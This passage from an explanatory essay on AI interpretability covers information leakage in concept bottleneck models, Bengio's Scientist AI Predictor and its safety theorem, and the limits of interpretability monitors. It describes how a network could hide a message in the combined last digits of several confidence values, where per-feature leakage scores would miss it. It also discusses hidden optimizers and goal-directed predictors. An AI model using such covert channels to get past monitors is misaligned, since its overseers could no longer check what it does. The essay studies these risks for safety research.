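Designers sometimes try to control the flow of information by sending it through named variables. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the answer from those features. Experiments have repeatedly found *leakage*, in which the values of these features carry information beyond what their names describe.

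Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five. The data contained no fours or fives, so the correct labels were always "no" and useless for any other question. Yet a second network, given only the two predicted probabilities, could tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The first network had finished training before the second task was introduced, so its training did not reward it for passing on this information. The probabilities carried the information because they varied with the shape of the digit.

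Leakage can also supply a missing variable. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the network had labelled variables for only two of them. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case. The highest AUC possible from the signs of two numbers alone is 0.875, but the network scored 0.999.

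Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two networks that both scored 1.000 on the features and 1.000 on the final answers. They then replaced the predicted features with the true ones. One network did as well as a final stage trained on true features, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of that standard, so it must have been relying on something else in the feature values. Their main measure of leakage, for a predicted feature $\hat c_i$ with true value $c_i$ and answer $y$, is

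$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, how much one variable reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty in the answer. The score is zero if the prediction reveals no more about the answer than the true feature does.

But a model can also score low because it bypasses its features. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a version that represents its uncertainty about each feature. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of the features.

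Rounding each feature to yes or no removes much of the leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy back to about 50% on two datasets where the features were irrelevant by design. Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes all of it. Parisini and colleagues treat models with separately trained binary features as free of leakage by definition, whereas *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) holds that a weaker form remains. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless binary features could together capture a surprising amount about the data. The two views on leakage are compatible if the extra information lies in the combination of features.

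### Slots that compute together

A score that measures variables only one or two at a time can miss a combination of them. Suppose an image has two features, and a network correctly reports that both are present, each with a confidence of 0.98 or 0.99. The last digit of the first confidence follows an irrelevant detail of the image that is present half the time. The last digit of the second follows the same detail, but the pattern is reversed whenever the answer is "yes".

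If half of the answers are "yes", neither digit alone helps predict the answer or the other digit. The CTL score is therefore zero, and so is Parisini and colleagues' second score, which compares pairs of features. But the two digits together determine the answer. To detect this, the tester has to try predicting the answer from all the variables at once.

Computation can be spread out in the same way. Let $a$ and $b$ be two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and take two LISTA layers with free matrices and a threshold of 1:

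$$h_1 = \mathrm{ST}(2a + 2b,\, 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ST}(a + b,\, 1), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{ST}(2h_1 - 6h_2,\, 1)$$

If one input is on, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the output is 1. If both are on, $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the output is 0. The two layers output 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. A single unit of this kind can't do that, because if each input alone pushes the weighted sum above the threshold, both together push it higher still.

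Large neural networks also consist of many such units, so small slots don't guarantee a simple network. The relevant measure is the combined size of all the slots that can influence one another. That total is still tiny for 20 step sizes, but with LISTA's 4,040 trained values, a tester would need one of the whole-network methods from earlier sections, such as a solver.

### A predictor built around Bayesian inference

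The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes restricting a very large learned part instead of shrinking it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without goals of its own. One component generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The inference machine has no freedom in choosing its output, which is supposed to be the best possible estimate of a probability.

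Here, the template is Bayesian inference, and the learned part is a neural network that approximates it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that GFlowNet training objectives could be used to sample and weight the theories. The balance conditions described earlier would then test whether the network samples theories in the right proportions.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out what they require of this network, which they call the Predictor:

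- It returns one probability per question, stored with a fixed number of bits.
- It keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- Its training data distinguish direct observations from claims. "The Earth is flat" enters only as a record that a named source said so.
- Training depends on a fixed dataset and never on what happened after someone used a prediction. They call this *consequence-invariance*.

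Separate code around the Predictor handles any actions. Before releasing an answer, this code queries the Predictor for the probability that the release will cause specified harms, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

An obvious objection is that training might produce a goal-directed Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that few networks would produce such a pattern by chance. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor:

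$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a trillion and training raised it at most a thousandfold, the risk would be at most one in a billion. If training could raise it a trillionfold, the bound would be 1, which every probability already satisfies.

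The theorem is only as strong as the case for these two numbers, which Bengio and colleagues argue are small but don't measure. The case for a small share is strongest if the errors are independent, because forty false reassurances with a one-in-ten chance each would then occur together with probability $10^{-40}$. But a single internal feature that lowered every estimate of harm on some topic could produce all forty at once, and such a feature might be much more likely than that. Consequence-invariance removes a direct reward for developing the feature, which is an advantage over training on outcomes, but it doesn't rule out the training data favouring the feature indirectly.

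The Predictor can also support its answers with intermediate statements, whose probabilities it estimates and combines. These statements are labelled variables with soft values, so the experiments on leakage are relevant to them. Bengio and colleagues argue that training penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent, and that any agent-like reasoning the network can put into words should appear in its explanations. They concede that some internal knowledge may never be expressed in words, and that an optimizer hidden in the weights remains a concern. A message encoded in the last digits of many probabilities would hardly affect their consistency, though storing fewer digits would leave less room for it.

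Other critics consider more than the Predictor. The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but treats the design as one layer of a system that needs safeguards throughout. Bengio and colleagues exclude several cases from their guarantee, including agents built on the Predictor and groups of interacting Predictors. The example with two confidences suggests that interaction deserves particular attention, since neither variable contained the message alone.

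The theorem also concerns how often training goes wrong, so it could lower the prior odds of goal-directed contents in the previous section's calculation. It doesn't show whether a particular trained Predictor is safe, and getting evidence about that still requires looking inside the network.

### What inspection can settle in a large slot

Inspecting a Predictor's internals is harder than inspecting those of most slots, because a Predictor has to forecast what people and other agents will do. Even a harmless one may contain planning machinery to model them. Finding such machinery wouldn't change the odds that a Predictor is goal-directed if harmless Predictors contained it just as often. The tester would have to establish what the plans are used for, as with chess networks, where look-ahead sometimes didn't determine the move.

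The leading research teams have scaled back their efforts to explain large networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering networks towards problems that bear directly on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact, but a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help within about 18 months.

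One reason for the change is that models increasingly reason without writing it down, so their output may reveal less. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them in production. According to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They may catch a large slot pursuing something unwanted, but the absence of an alert is much weaker evidence than a full list of transitions.

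Work by the company Goodfire on Qwen3-32B, an open language model, gives grounds for more optimism. Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the work in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important progress but disagrees with commentators who took it to mean that interpretability was nearly solved.

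Rejecting it seems right for the purpose here. In the two-layer example, $h_1$ clearly detects that at least one input is on, and $h_2$ that both are. Neither unit detects that exactly one is on, which the next layer computes by combining them. Knowing each unit's job makes the combination much easier to work out, but someone still has to work out every combination that could affect the output. If 10% of the poles in a million-pole slot were unexplained, that would be 100,000 poles.

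### What the restrictions cost

For some problems, a small learned part works as well as a large one. Ablin and colleagues compared full LISTA with a network that learns only step sizes, using 64 pixels and 256 patterns. The step-size network had one trained number per layer, compared with 16,386 for full LISTA. With a high penalty ($\lambda = 0.8$), the step-size network came closest to the Lasso solution on both artificial data and images of digits. With a low penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$), full LISTA did better.

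The difference arises because larger steps are safe only when few patterns are in use. For large random dictionaries with four patterns per pixel, Ablin and colleagues' formula gives steps about 5.5 times the textbook size if 2% of the patterns are in use, but only 2.5 times if 20% are. A designer can use the formula to estimate the loss of speed beforehand.

Restricting a network to labelled features can reduce accuracy much more. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) trained networks to identify bird species from 22 named features, too few for the task. A network restricted to those features identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. One with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%, predicted the named features about equally well, and responded better when people corrected those features. The five most important values for each species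 were nearly the same in both networks.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign and that designers should control it rather than try to eliminate it. That is reasonable for a bird guide that would otherwise be wrong half the time. For someone worried about a network's goals, the 500 unlabelled values are a channel that nobody has interpreted, and accurate use of the other 22 is little evidence of what it carries. Where people know what the missing features are, adding them by name would be safer.

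The cost of Scientist AI is harder to estimate. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has raised about $35 million and that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive. The effect of separating observations from claims on accuracy is also still unknown, because Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for that step, not a finished algorithm.
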